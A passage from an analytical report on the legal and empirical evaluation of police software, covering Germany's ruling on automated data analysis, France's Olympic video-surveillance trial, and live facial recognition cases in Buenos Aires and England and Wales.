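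The judges asked how police could tell whether a record in the case management system was relevant to preventing a crime. The ministry replied that nobody could ever rule this out. In its view, no one in the system was "uninvolved", because having a record there made a person "involved". Police were also supposed to label data according to how they had obtained it, to keep the results of intrusive surveillance out of ordinary searches. Everyone at the hearing who addressed the labeling agreed that police were not doing it.

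Hesse's data protection commissioner (Hessischer Beauftragter für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit) had criticised the legal basis before the court. Yet his annual report for 2022, *Einundfünfzigster Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz und Fünfter Bericht zur Informationsfreiheit* (2023), records no serious breaches in his checks on the police. This is consistent with his criticism, since the police can comply with a law that permits too much.

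### Why analysis is a separate intrusion

Two groups of complainants brought the case. A coalition that included journalists and lawyers filed the Hamburg complaint in November 2020, according to *Trojans for the Office for the Protection of the Constitution*, an account by the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties group that helped bring the complaint. The complainants relied on the right to informational self-determination, which German courts derive from the constitution to protect people's control over their personal data.

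The judges found two intrusions. The first occurs when police reuse data outside the investigation in which they collected it. German law already dealt with this by tying data to the purpose of its collection. The second comes from the analysis itself, because combining records can reveal things that no single record contains. Suppose a man reports a stolen bicycle, witnesses a car accident and appears on the contact list of a seized phone. Each record is harmless alone, but together they may show where he spends his time and whom he knows, and may link him to a suspect he has met once. The purpose rule dates from a time when officers combined records by hand and didn't have time to make most such profiles.

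How much justification the state needs therefore depends on what the law lets the software do. The judges considered two main factors: the kind and amount of data, and the method of analysis. An analysis intrudes less if the law excludes biometric data or data from intelligence services, limits access to a few officers, or requires them to add files by hand for each search. It also intrudes less if it identifies dangerous places rather than people. It intrudes more if officers can search without a known person or fact to start from, or if the software evaluates people itself.

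The court matched these degrees of intrusion with conditions for use:

| What the law lets the analysis do | What the law must require |
|---|---|
| Intrude seriously, for example by building profiles of people from almost unlimited data | An identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life or the security of the state |
| Intrude less seriously, because the law limits the data and methods | Either an identifiable danger to an interest of at least considerable weight, or a particularly weighty interest with a lower threshold |
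| Reveal only what officers could realistically have found by hand, more slowly | Possibly no more than respect for the purpose for which police collected the data |

An identifiable danger exists only if specific facts indicate what kind of incident may happen within a foreseeable time and that particular people are likely to be involved. A general belief that burglars tend to reoffend is not enough.

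Base rates help explain why open-ended searches worried the judges. Suppose a platform holds records on a million people, 100 of whom are planning a serious crime, and a statistical pattern fits 90 of the planners but only 0.1% of everyone else. A search for that pattern would also flag about 1,000 people who are planning nothing, so only about 8% of the people flagged would be planning a crime. A search that begins with a known suspect's car avoids most of this problem because it covers far fewer people. The judges held, without doing this calculation, that police may not search large amounts of personal data for unknown patterns unless the search has specific grounds or the law restricts the methods.

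### Self-learning systems

The judges saw a particular danger in self-learning systems, which can refine the profiles that police use or create new ones. As such a system changes, people may become unable to work out how it reached a result. It may also discriminate. Software from private companies or foreign states may let outsiders read or manipulate the data unnoticed.

The court allowed police to use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards. If a law permits analysis before there is an identifiable danger, the law itself must rule out self-learning systems and limit how much the software does automatically. Police cannot meet this requirement merely by configuring the program cautiously. Agencies may settle technical details, but they must write them down and publish them, because most people never learn that police have analysed their data and so cannot challenge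 the analysis.

The judges wrote much less about testing. They required safeguards against the high error rates of complex data matching, and suggested that legislators may need to have the state monitor the software's performance over time. But they did not decide what those safeguards should be, because they found the complaints inadmissible on that point. They also did not require police to validate the software before using it.

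### Judging the widest permitted use

At the hearing, Hesse described a police practice narrower than the wording of its law. Officers started from a crime that had been committed or suspected, then asked whether similar crimes were likely to follow. The judges thought this approach could be a starting point for a narrower law. But they also learned that for some types of crime the police always assumed more would follow, and that the police routinely treated all the data on the platform as suitable. Hesse had not published its practice, so the court could not examine it further.

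Good police practice could not have made the laws constitutional, because the judges assessed the most intrusive use that the wording allowed, regardless of what the police intended or what current software could do. Hamburg's change from "analysis" to "interpretation" made no difference, because the new word did not exclude anything.

A law usually outlasts the version of the software that its drafters had in mind, and a supplier can add functions without a new vote. This is a reason to judge the law by what it permits, even if that may seem harsh on police who had used their powers with some restraint. This approach also allowed the German judges to assess Hamburg's law although no one had ever used it, whereas the Dutch judges in the SyRI case could not check the State's claims about its secret model. A parliament can examine a bill in the same way, by identifying the worst thing it would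 permit, though it still would not learn how often a particular program makes mistakes.

The court declared Hamburg's crime prevention power void, since nothing suggested that the city's police planned to use it soon. Hesse's police used theirs regularly, so the court kept it in force until Hesse replaced it, but no later than 30 September 2023. In the meantime, Hesse's police could use it only if specific facts suggested that someone had committed a particularly serious crime and they expected similar crimes that would endanger lives or the security of the state. They had to justify each analysis in writing and leave out data from phone tapping, undercover officers and similar measures. The separate power to avert dangers remained in force in both states.

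### New laws after the judgment

Hesse's governing parties proposed a replacement law on 21 March 2023, less than five weeks after the judgment, and the Hessischer Landtag (2023) collected expert statements on it. The new law dates from 29 June. Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026) criticise it in *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, written on behalf of a German hackers' association. By their account, the law now lists the types of data that police may analyse and excludes data from bugged homes and remote searches of computers. The more data the access covers, the fewer officers may have it, and more complex analysis requires a more serious reason.

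In December 2024 Hesse also lifted restrictions on AI. The government wanted to use AI to extend hessenDATA's capabilities, and Kurz and colleagues conclude that the law now permits self-learning systems. Under the 2023 judgment, Hesse can justify this only if the law requires an identifiable danger and provides special safeguards. The law requires reliable methods that avoid discrimination, and police must consult the data protection commissioner before significantly changing the system. But Kurz and colleagues object that the law sets no binding procedure for checking whether an update has introduced errors or bias. They also cite research by journalists suggesting that Hesse responded to the judgment by hiding some results from officers while still processing the underlying data.

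Tobias Singelnstein, a law professor who represented the complainants against Hesse's first law, has filed a new complaint against the amended version. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) has published a July 2025 complaint against Bavaria's law. Both laws were still under challenge in early September 2026, when *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) described a wave of similar federal and state legislation.

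Several states again signed contracts before they had a law. Bavaria concluded a framework contract with Palantir in March 2022. Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023) reports that Bavaria's interior minister announced on the day of the 2023 judgment that he would create a legal basis for the new system. Baden-Württemberg bought the software through Bavaria's contract without a tender of its own, according to the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Verwendung der Palantir-Software in der Landesverwaltung Baden-Württemberg*. Its government points out that it began drafting a law before signing. But the state already had a contract when the parliamentary committee backed the bill. The committee did so on 22 October 2025, according to the Landtag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses des Inneren, für Digitalisierung und Kommunen* (2025).

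Bavaria commissioned the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology to review the software's source code, which it did in 2023 at a cost of €430,000. Kurz and colleagues object that the review did not cover later changes to the program or estimate how often it produces false hits. As far as they know, nobody has reviewed the source code in Hesse.

The federal government wants similar powers for the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* (Rohrbach 2026) argues that the bills leave open how to prevent discrimination, keep humans in control and give people an effective remedy. *Die Analyse vergisst nichts* (Bergemann and Kinz 2026) questions why legislators make so little use of the limits that the court described in detail, especially limits on the data. *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* (Botta 2026) argues that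 the laws are unconstitutional because they let police permanently merge data on suspects, victims and witnesses before anyone runs a search. The court has not yet decided that point.

### Does the analysis work?

The police have a plausible case for the software. Dirk Peglow, who heads a detectives' union, urged the states to legislate quickly, saying his colleagues were fighting criminal networks with 20-year-old methods. DW's *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'* (2023) describes how police traced a suspect in cash-machine bombings through a car. According to a paper published by FragDenStaat, a freedom of information platform, Palantir's software helped Hesse's police stop an Islamist attack.

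The judges accepted that automated analysis can produce leads that police could not find as effectively by less intrusive means. But the police's examples of success are anecdotes, and even a dozen would be weak evidence about a tool that police use 14,000 times a year. Evaluating the tool would require counting how many searches produced a useful lead, how many led police to investigate someone uninvolved, and how many of the leads an ordinary search would also have found. Neither the judgment nor the police's examples include these figures. Hesse could collect them by following up a random sample of searches.

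Evaluations of predictive policing elsewhere have found mixed results for forecasts about places and discouraging ones for forecasts about people. In a randomized trial in Los Angeles, Mohler and colleagues (2015) found that patrols guided by their model reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, though some of the researchers had a stake in the company selling it. Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood (2014) evaluated a similar approach in Shreveport, Louisiana, and found no statistically significant fall in property crime. Gerstner (2018) studied burglary forecasts in Baden-Württemberg and could not establish a clear benefit. Chicago's police listed people they thought likely to be involved in gun violence. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) found that people on the list were about as likely as similar people to be shot or killed, but more likely to be arrested for a shooting. These studies tested forecasts,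 whereas hessenDATA searches for links between records, so they cannot establish whether it works.

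## France's Olympic law on algorithmic video surveillance

The German judgment did not establish how often police software helps or misleads officers. France's parliament ordered an evaluation to answer this question for another kind of software, which analyzes camera feeds at large events. Article 10 of the *Loi no 2023-380 du 19 mai 2023* (2023), a law passed for the Paris Olympics, authorized the software only as a trial ending on 31 March 2025. The evaluation found that the software rarely led to an intervention, and the trial could not establish how many incidents the software missed. Parliament has since widened the trial and extended it to 2030.

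### What the law allowed

The software analyses video in real time and alerts an operator when it detects one of eight events listed in a government decree: an abandoned object, a weapon, someone going the wrong way, an intrusion into a restricted area, a person on the ground after a fall, a crowd movement, excessive crowd density, or a fire. The operator looks at the feed and decides whether to send anyone. The law banned facial recognition and other uses of biometric data, and an alert could not by itself justify a decision about a person.

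Police, fire services and the security staff of the national railway SNCF and the Paris transport network RATP could use the software. They could use it only to protect sports, recreational or cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people, including on the public transport serving those events. The prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorize each use, for at most a month.

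Nice, Marseille and other French cities had bought algorithmic video surveillance systems before the 2023 law, according to the trial evaluation committee's report, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). In July 2022 the data protection authority, the CNIL, said that only a specific law could authorize the police to use them. The 2023 law therefore restricted some existing practice as well as permitting a new one. SNCF and RATP cancelled tests they had planned under a European research programme because the law did not cover them.

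### Advice and tests before use

French government bills must come with an impact study that explains why the law is needed and what effects the government expects. Ministers discussed this bill on 22 December 2022, according to Bellivier and Guillard (2023). The state did not invite bids for the software until August 2023, so no study written for the bill could have given the error rates of the products the state eventually used.

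Officials chose the eight events using a national risk analysis for the Games, to which 25 public and private bodies contributed. It ranked lone gunmen, abandoned objects, intrusions and dense crowds among the most serious risks. The analysis covered threats to the Games, not how the software could fail, and it could not show that the software would reduce those threats. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2023) told members of parliament before the vote that the government could not demonstrate that the Games made the software necessary.

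In its opinion on the bill, the CNIL called even a trial a turning point for the role of AI in surveillance. The Council of State, which advises the French government on bills, had no constitutional objection to a limited trial but recommended safeguards, including suitable training data, automatic logs, a way to stop the software immediately and a test phase before use. Parliament adopted much of this advice but chose a shorter trial than the 18 months the council had suggested.

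More than 60 members of the lower house then challenged the law before the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court. *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023) upheld the article because of its limits, including the restriction to certain events, constant human control and the ban on facial recognition. The court added one condition, that the prefect must end an authorization as soon as the reasons for it no longer apply, where the law had said only that he "may" do so.

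The law also required a test in conditions similar to real use, with a validation report, but it set no maximum error rate. France's national metrology laboratory tested five competing products on video that the interior ministry had prepared, using criteria discussed with the CNIL's staff. This was more testing than Australia did before Robodebt. But detection performance in these tests made up only about 22% of each bidder's mark, while price made up 40%.

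The company Wintics won the contracts for the Paris region and for public transport. Its competitor Videtics won the contract for the south-east, where only the city of Cannes took part. A third company won the contract for the rest of the country, but nobody there used its product.

The schedule left little time for preparation. The ministry chose the suppliers in December 2023, and operators had about four months to calibrate the software before the Games. The evaluation committee settled its protocol on 25 July 2024, three months after the first live use and one day before the Games opened.

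### What the software detected

Between April and December 2024, the Paris police, RATP, SNCF and Cannes used the software at 33 events, in about 70 places and on about 800 cameras. The software cost about €880,000. The operators' own counts show large differences between functions:

| Operator and period | Function | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Share wrong |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RATP, Olympics | Intrusion | 1,546 | 324 | 21% |
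| | Crowd density | 346 | 41 | 12% |
| | Abandoned objects | 193 | 151 | 78% |
| SNCF, six events | Intrusion | 893 | 233 | 26% |
| | Abandoned objects | 629 | 423 | 67% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd density | 401 | 42 | 10% |
| | Wrong direction | 21 | 0 | 0% |
| | Fire | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| | Crowd movement | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Correct alerts were often useless because the software could not distinguish maintenance workers in a tunnel from anyone else. RATP considered only 14 of its 2,085 Olympic alerts operationally relevant. SNCF received 270 alerts about abandoned objects during the Olympics, of which 168 were wrong, 81 were about cleaning equipment, and 21 were relevant in the railway's view.

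Intrusion detection worked best. It detected people crossing railway tracks, including a man climbing under a Eurostar locomotive at the Gare du Nord. Shadows, insects and branches moving in the wind caused errors. Perspective did too, since a person on a platform can appear to be on the track in a flat image.

Of the functions that the transport operators used, detecting abandoned objects gave the most trouble. The software flagged benches, bins and puddles as abandoned objects, and sometimes flagged people sitting still, including homeless people. It could also miss an abandoned bag if a stranger stood next to it. This was disappointing for SNCF, which sets up a security perimeter around some 14,000 unattended objects a year.

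Crowd density detection looks accurate in the table, but operators had often set the threshold high to avoid too many alerts. For crowd movements, RATP set the minimum speed so high that it received no alerts during the Olympics, so the results provide very little evidence of how well that function works.

Fire and fall detection performed very poorly. The software misidentified car headlights, shop signs and sunlit fountains as fires, and in Cannes it once misidentified the pavement as a person on the ground. The Paris police dropped fall detection after calibration.

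Only Cannes tried to detect guns. At its film festival in May 2024, the software set off alerts when people stretched out an arm or scratched their nose, and it missed some guns that police officers wore close to their bodies. It later recognised soldiers' rifles at the Christmas market, where the cameras were lower and staff had more time to adjust them.

The software also produced too many alerts during the festival. It generated 37,194 from 17 cameras in 13 days, or about two a minute, day and night, for the single officer on duty. Officers dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required sending anyone. Cannes raised the thresholds at the later events, and the officers became more positive. The Cannes officers made only one check on the ground in the whole trial, over a blunt katana that someone had won at a fair.

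The other operators also intervened rarely. SNCF counted seven interventions, six for intrusions and one for an abandoned object. The Paris police said 55 of their 431 Paralympic alerts had led the control room to act, but the Comité d'évaluation attributes only one police intervention on the ground to the software, at the rowing venue in Vaires-sur-Marne. RATP claims 62 "operational interventions", but according to the committee, RATP staff referred 62 cases to the security control room and only a few led to an intervention.

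The number of interventions somewhat understates the software's value, because when an operator checks an alert and finds nothing wrong, the network may avoid closing a station. RATP also used the alerts to see where passengers regularly walked onto the tracks and placed staff there. Even so, the committee called the number of interventions extremely low for the money and equipment involved. One police officer told the committee that the software was not ready yet, though it might be in the future.

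### What the trial could not measure

All these figures are based on alerts, so they leave out the events the software missed. Suppose it sends 100 intrusion alerts and 75 are correct. It may have caught 75 of 80 intruders or 75 of 750, but 25% of its alerts would be wrong in both cases. Raising the alert threshold usually reduces wrong alerts but makes the software miss more events, and several operators raised theirs without measuring how many more it missed.

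The committee repeatedly asked operators to watch a sample of footage and count the missed events, but only some did, and only occasionally. It also wanted staff to stage incidents, for example by leaving a bag in a station. Such checks can take little work. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software had detected two police patrols in a restricted area, and the committee asked whether it had missed any others. The police checked and found that there had been no other patrols there that day.

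The trial also did not compare video operators who had the software with those who did not. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen video operators, so nobody is watching most of the feeds at any moment. Software that catches half the intrusions on an unwatched camera could therefore be an improvement. But guards, drivers and passengers also report intruders, so the software helps only with incidents they would have missed or noticed later. The transport operators could have measured this benefit by switching the alerts on for a random half of the days or cameras and comparing how many incidents staff found, and how fast. RATP reportedly halved its response time after an alert, but without such a comparison it is hard to know how much of that was due to the software.

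The Games were an odd setting for a test because so many police officers, soldiers and volunteers were present that they would have noticed most problems anyway. In one case, the police pointed a camera with the software at a stadium side entrance that officers were already guarding. SNCF did not use the software in the stations near the Stade de France because it had plenty of staff there. The committee found the software more useful at ordinary events and on large, thinly guarded sites such as the riverbank at Vaires-sur-Marne.

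The committee depended heavily on the operators for its data, and the Paris police kept no statistics during the Olympics, saying officers were not yet familiar enough with the software. One of the committee's two groups represented users of the software, including the police, SNCF and RATP. This group helped approve the findings on technical performance, but only the independent members wrote the part on public opinion. To the committee's credit, its findings were still unflattering. It concluded that the trial could not support any general judgment on AI in video surveillance, and left politicians to decide whether to end or extend the trial.

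### From 2025 to 2030

The push for an extension began before the evaluation was finished. On 25 September 2024, less than three weeks after the Paralympics, the Paris police prefect, Laurent Nuñez, told a parliamentary committee that he strongly favoured renewing the trial and would press for it.

The report came out in January 2025. A review by the Sénat, the upper house, found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. It did see several arguments for an extension, including the users' unanimous support. A report of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, likewise concluded that it was too early to judge the software and that this justified continuing the trial.

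Parliament then added an extension to a law on security in public transport. In April 2025 the Conseil constitutionnel struck the extension down because it was too loosely related to the original bill. The judges did not rule on whether the software worked or was proportionate. The authorization had already expired on 31 March, which stopped the trial for a while.

A law for the 2030 Winter Games in the French Alps revived the authorization until 2027, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026). The government office responsible for the Paris Games had argued in the evaluation report that the software would suit large, unfenced mountain sites. This is plausible after Vaires-sur-Marne, but an authorization that ends in 2027 could at most serve as preparation for the 2030 Games.

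In summer 2026 parliament passed a broader security law known as RIPOST, sponsored by Nuñez, who had become interior minister. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld nearly all of it. Article 50 extends the trial to 2030. It also lets police use the software outside events, around buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, whether that exposure is permanent or due to exceptional circumstances. The interior ministry will decide which kinds of places qualify. An authorization can now last three months, and the prefect can renew it for as long as the threat persists. As of September 2026, La Quadrature du Net did not know whether the government would reappoint an evaluation committee.

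### Learning or a way to make the system permanent

Supporters of trial laws can point to lessons from this one. The trial showed how badly rain, station furniture and high camera positions affected the software, which laboratory tests had not shown. The operators learned which functions to drop, and the public could read the results. Members of the lower house had proposed publishing the results in *Amendement No CL201* (Belluco, Regol and colleagues, 2023), which a parliamentary committee adopted.

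Users of the software also seem to have kept to the legal limits. The evaluation found no use for unauthorized purposes and no discriminatory choice of sites. During the Olympics, a marten damaged fibre-optic cables near the Château de Vincennes three nights in a row, and the police considered using the software to identify the cause. The law did not clearly cover this use and the paperwork would have taken too long, so officers identified the animal by watching the footage themselves.

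The 2026 extension's longer authorizations at more ordinary places are a logical response to the evaluation. Operators had said they needed more time to calibrate the software, and the committee had found the software more useful away from heavily policed events.

From the start, critics expected the trial to become permanent. In April 2023, the think tank Renaissance Numérique (2023) called it a "pseudo-experiment". The national human rights commission, CNCDH (2024), saw it as a new stage in an expansion of public surveillance that began with a 1995 law on cameras. La Quadrature du Net describes a "strategy of small steps", in which each extension looks too minor to provoke a real debate. The CNIL had warned in 2019, when discussing facial recognition, that trials should not be a way to get people used to intrusive surveillance.

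The dates mostly support the critics. The prefect asked for renewal four months before the evaluation appeared, when his own force had no statistics from the Olympics. Parliament waited for the report in 2025, but then treated the lack of evidence as a reason to continue. In 2026 it widened the trial before the previous extension had run out, so nobody could yet have evaluated that period as a whole. This does not prove that the government planned a permanent system in 2023, because the same sequence could have occurred if police liked the tool and legislators were reluctant to take it away.

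France extended its camera trial after an inconclusive result, whereas Amsterdam ended its welfare fraud model after an inconclusive bias test. The French approach gives operators little reason to measure what the software misses, since the trial is extended without that measurement and a bad result could end it.

A trial law could reverse this incentive by stating in advance what operators must show. For intrusion detection, for example, it could require evidence that the software catches a set share of intruders in staged tests and that staff find more intruders with it than without it. The authorization for that function would lapse unless operators published both results before the end date. Parliament could still vote to extend the authorization without those results, but it would have to openly depart from its own standard.

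## Live facial recognition in Buenos Aires and in England and Wales

France's Olympic law allowed software to detect abandoned bags and dense crowds but banned facial recognition. Police in Buenos Aires and in parts of England and Wales were already using live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. In both places, judges later found that the authorities had not examined the technology properly before using it. The best-documented harm in Buenos Aires came from errors in the list of wanted people. The British judges objected that officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where, and that the police had not found out whether the software was biased.

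### From a face to an alert

The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the leading British judgment on live facial recognition, describes how the technology works. Police choose photographs for a watchlist, and the software converts each face into a set of numbers. It does the same with every face that passes the camera, then compares that face with each one on the watchlist and gives each comparison a similarity score. If a score is above a set threshold, the software alerts an officer. The manufacturer usually suggests the threshold, but most systems let the police change it.

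As with the French cameras, the system gives fewer false alerts at a higher threshold but misses more wanted people, especially those whose photograph is poor or whose head is turned.

The length of the watchlist matters too. Let *q* be the chance that the faces of two different people score above the threshold, and *W* the number of people on the list. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that a passer-by who is not on the list sets off a false alert is

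1 − (1 − *q*)^*W*,

which is close to *qW* as long as it is small. A list ten times as long therefore produces about ten times as many false alerts from the same crowd.

A correct match shows that the passer-by is the person in the photograph, but the police have reason to stop that person only if the watchlist is correct.

### The fugitive list in Buenos Aires

Buenos Aires launched its fugitive facial recognition system (Sistema de Reconocimiento Facial de Prófugos, or SRFP) in April 2019. According to El Cronista's *El polémico plan del Gobierno que usa cámaras para reconocer delincuentes*, the city's deputy head of government, Diego Santilli, argued for the system on the grounds that nobody could remember the faces of thousands of wanted people. He promised that police would use it only to find people the courts were looking for.

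The Buenos Aires ministry of justice and security authorized live facial recognition through Resolution 398/2019, without a vote by the city's legislature. The resolution strictly limited the system's use and required the city to destroy a person's data once the court order against them ended. According to Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026), nobody carried out an impact assessment first.

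Danaide installed the system. It covered 300 cameras and reportedly used software from another firm, NtechLab, according to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires' controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo*. The watchlist came from CONARC, the national database of arrest warrants. The system took identity numbers from CONARC, fetched the matching biometric data from the national identity registry, and loaded that data into the search engine behind the cameras. It did this automatically and without monitoring, according to Abel (2026), in *Controles al reconocimiento facial*.

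If a clerk entered the wrong identity number, the system retrieved the wrong person's face and searched for that person. The Star's *Reboot of Buenos Aires facial recognition plan fuels privacy fears* (2024) recounts that police arrested Guillermo Ibarrola as he left a train station in 2019, for a robbery hundreds of miles away in a place he had never visited. The robbery suspect had the same name, and someone had entered Ibarrola's identity number instead of the suspect's. Biometric Update's *Problems in Argentina's justice system exacerbated by public facial recognition* reports that he spent six days in brutal conditions before police moved him to the city where the robbery had happened and the mistake came to light. The software had recognised him correctly, so a more accurate algorithm would not have prevented the arrest.

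The city could have discovered this problem before the launch, without testing any software, by having an analyst compare a few hundred CONARC entries with the court files. The official in charge of CONARC later told the court that using the database for facial recognition could produce false positives, because of management problems and errors in the data that courts supplied. An update in 2020 cut the database from 46,000 records to 33,000. Some of the deleted records may have been correct once and become outdated, but an outdated warrant can also get someone arrested.

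Canal Abierto's *Revés judicial para el Gran Hermano porteño* (2023) reports that 1,648 people were detained, 141 of them (about one in twelve) because of false positives. Biometric Update similarly reports 140 police checks or arrests caused by database errors. The city's deputy head in 2022, Emmanuel Ferrario, claimed during a Twitter argument that facial recognition had led to the detention of more than 2,000 murderers and rapists, according to El Cronista's *El vicejefe de Gobierno porteño cruzó a Milei*. That is hard to reconcile with a total of 1,648 people detained for any reason.

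### Ten million requests for biometric data

The city switched the system off in spring 2020 because pandemic masks made it less effective. That October, the legislature added facial recognition to the city's public security law. By then, legislators had about a year of results and could have asked how many of the people detained were not fugitives. A digital rights group, the Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino (ODIA), sued over both the 2019 resolution and the new law (ruling in *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA sobre amparo*, 2022). The human rights organisation CELS joined the case.

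The lawsuit also revealed a problem with how the city used data from the national identity registry. In February 2019 the city had signed an agreement that gave it access to the data and required it to delete the data afterwards, according to Ministerio Público Fiscal (2023), the federal prosecution service. The city then retrieved biometric data about ten million times, or about 250 times for each person on its list of fugitives, which Amnesty International says never held more than about 40,000 people.

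The city may have retrieved some people's data repeatedly or for other police work, so the number does not prove that the cameras were looking for ten million people. Tomás Pomar, ODIA's president, told Abel that the requests did not specify their purpose and that nobody monitored the traffic, so it may now be impossible to tell what each request was for. A computer analysis provides better evidence. It found that someone had loaded 15,459 people who were not in CONARC into the facial recognition search engine. No court had ordered a search for them. El Marplatense's *La Justicia detectó el uso irregular de datos biométricos en CABA* reports that the people whose data the city accessed included politicians, trade unionists, judges and journalists.

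A risk analysis in 2019 could have examined who was able to add a face to the list and whether the system recorded each addition, though it could not have predicted who would misuse the system.

### The rulings and the conditions for a restart

In April 2022, Judge Roberto Gallardo suspended Buenos Aires's live facial recognition system. La Nación's *La justicia obligó al gobierno porteño a suspender el sistema de reconocimiento* traces his order to the detention of a woman who should not have been on the list. The city's highest court removed him from the case in July and sided with the city on his interim order, according to La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022).

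This victory lasted only until 7 September, when another judge, Elena Liberatori, held that the city had introduced the system unconstitutionally, without the protections its own laws required. She also found abuses of authority by the people operating it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Judge declares Buenos Aires’ Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional*. The law firm Marval explains in *Buenos Aires Face Recognition System Declared Unconstitutional* (2022) that she left facial recognition open to the city but made its use depend on oversight bodies that existed and functioned.

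An appeal court upheld her decision in April 2023. According to CELS (2023), the ruling confirmed that the city had operated the system outside the law that regulates it and without oversight. Before restarting the system, the city would have to assess its impact, test whether the software treats some groups of people worse than others, and get the oversight bodies working, and it could have done most of this in 2019.

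Assessing the system's risks afterwards proved difficult. In February 2024, according to a news report reposted by the user remixtures, a court kept the system off because there was no agreed way to audit it, and told the city and the campaigners to work out a method and a budget together. Danaide said it could not supply information about the software because it only held a licence for another company's product. Asking for audit rights before signing the contract would have put the city in a stronger position.

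Abel describes three possible audits. The simplest treats the software as a black box, feeding in faces and checking whether the results are worse for some groups. Another examines the data and their effect on privacy, and the most thorough tests each module separately. A black-box test of the face matching could give a perfect score and still miss both Ibarrola's wrong identity number and the 15,459 people who should not have been in the system.

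The system was still suspended when Amnesty International finished its report, published in August 2026. In October, Abel reported that the court had lifted the suspension on condition that the system can be audited, though the kind of audit was still undecided. He is the only source for this. Even if he is right, the cameras have apparently not resumed searching for fugitives. The city wants a new supplier and has reportedly already hired the US company Clearview AI. Judges would request each addition to the list, instead of names being transferred automatically from CONARC. The supplier could not train its own AI on the city's footage.

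Having judges approve each entry would address the worst failure, provided they check the identity number as well as the warrant. The court case has had less effect elsewhere in Argentina, where *Reconocimiento facial* (Brodersen, 2025) found several provinces adopting systems like the one the city had to suspend.

### The South Wales trial

In England and Wales, police began using live facial recognition in the 2010s without any law written for it. They relied on their common law power to collect information for policing, along with general data protection law, a code of practice for surveillance cameras and their own policies.

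South Wales Police led the national trial, with Home Office funding. The force used the technology about 50 times at large public events between May 2017 and April 2019, and may have scanned 500,000 faces. Its watchlists held 400 to 800 people, including suspects, people wanted on warrants, missing people and anyone "of possible interest" for intelligence purposes. When the software found a possible match, an officer compared the two pictures before anyone approached the person. If there was no match, the system deleted the biometric data immediately.

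Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, said the cameras had filmed him twice, on a busy shopping street in December 2017 and outside a defence exhibition the following March. The first time, the police were looking for 919 people. The software produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and the police made two arrests. At the exhibition it produced one correct match and the police made no arrests. The numbers are small, but most of the correct matches did not lead to an arrest.

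Bridges sued with support from the organisation Liberty and lost in the Divisional Court in 2019. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal on three of five grounds. *Case Law, R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable* (Tomlinson, 2020) calls the case the first successful legal challenge to the technology.

### Who, where and with what bias

The first ground was that the trial lacked the basis in law that Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires. The police compared facial recognition to taking photographs or using ordinary CCTV, which need little specific regulation. The judges disagreed because the technology was new, it automatically processed sensitive data, and nearly all the people it scanned were of no interest to the police. They placed it somewhere between photography and keeping people's fingerprints and DNA.

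On that basis, the existing rules left officers too much discretion. They did not make clear whom officers could put on a watchlist, and they set no criteria for where officers could use the cameras. The judges thought that settling who could be listed might also settle where the cameras could be used, since police would normally go where they had reason to expect people on the list.

But the judges accepted that clearer police policies could be enough, without an Act of Parliament, and they declined to say what those policies should contain. Three years later, the German Constitutional Court was stricter about police data analysis and required the legislature to write the main limits into the law. The British approach let forces resume using the technology quickly, and it meant that the police largely wrote their own rules for it.

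Another successful ground concerned the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). South Wales Police had written one, but it assumed that the technology did not infringe Article 8. The judges held that it therefore failed to properly assess the risks to people's rights or the measures needed to address them. The police could have corrected this legal mistake without measuring any error rates. Critics also objected to Western Australia's 2026 privacy assessment, so writing an assessment does not always satisfy them.

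The third successful ground of appeal came closer to requiring a test. Under the Equality Act 2010, public bodies must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, including unintentional discrimination. South Wales Police had never tried to find out, through its own checks or independent ones, whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer would not reveal its training data, for commercial reasons. The judges found this understandable but said it did not relieve the police of their duty. They said that having an officer check each match was not enough either, because officers also misidentify people.

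The judges ruled that using the software was unlawful because the police did not know whether it was biased. They did not find that it was biased. A general equality law, drafted without facial recognition in mind, therefore required more evidence about the software than the DPIA rules did.

Bridges lost on proportionality because the judges rejected the argument that the benefits of the two deployments were too small to justify their effect on him.

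### What later tests found about the threshold

In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, published a test of the software used by South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police, London's main force. Volunteers whose pictures were on a watchlist walked past the cameras among ordinary crowds. At a threshold of 0.6, the software recognised 89% of them. It wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000 people, and one in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000, as the formula above predicts.

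These rates sound tiny, but how many alerts are right also depends on how many wanted people walk past. Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera with a watchlist of 10,000:

| Wanted people in the crowd | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 44.5 | 16.7 | 73% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 16.7 | 21% |

Both rows use the same software and threshold, so the difference again comes from the base rate. The "where" question therefore matters in practice, because most alerts could be wrong in a place where police have no particular reason to expect anyone on their list.

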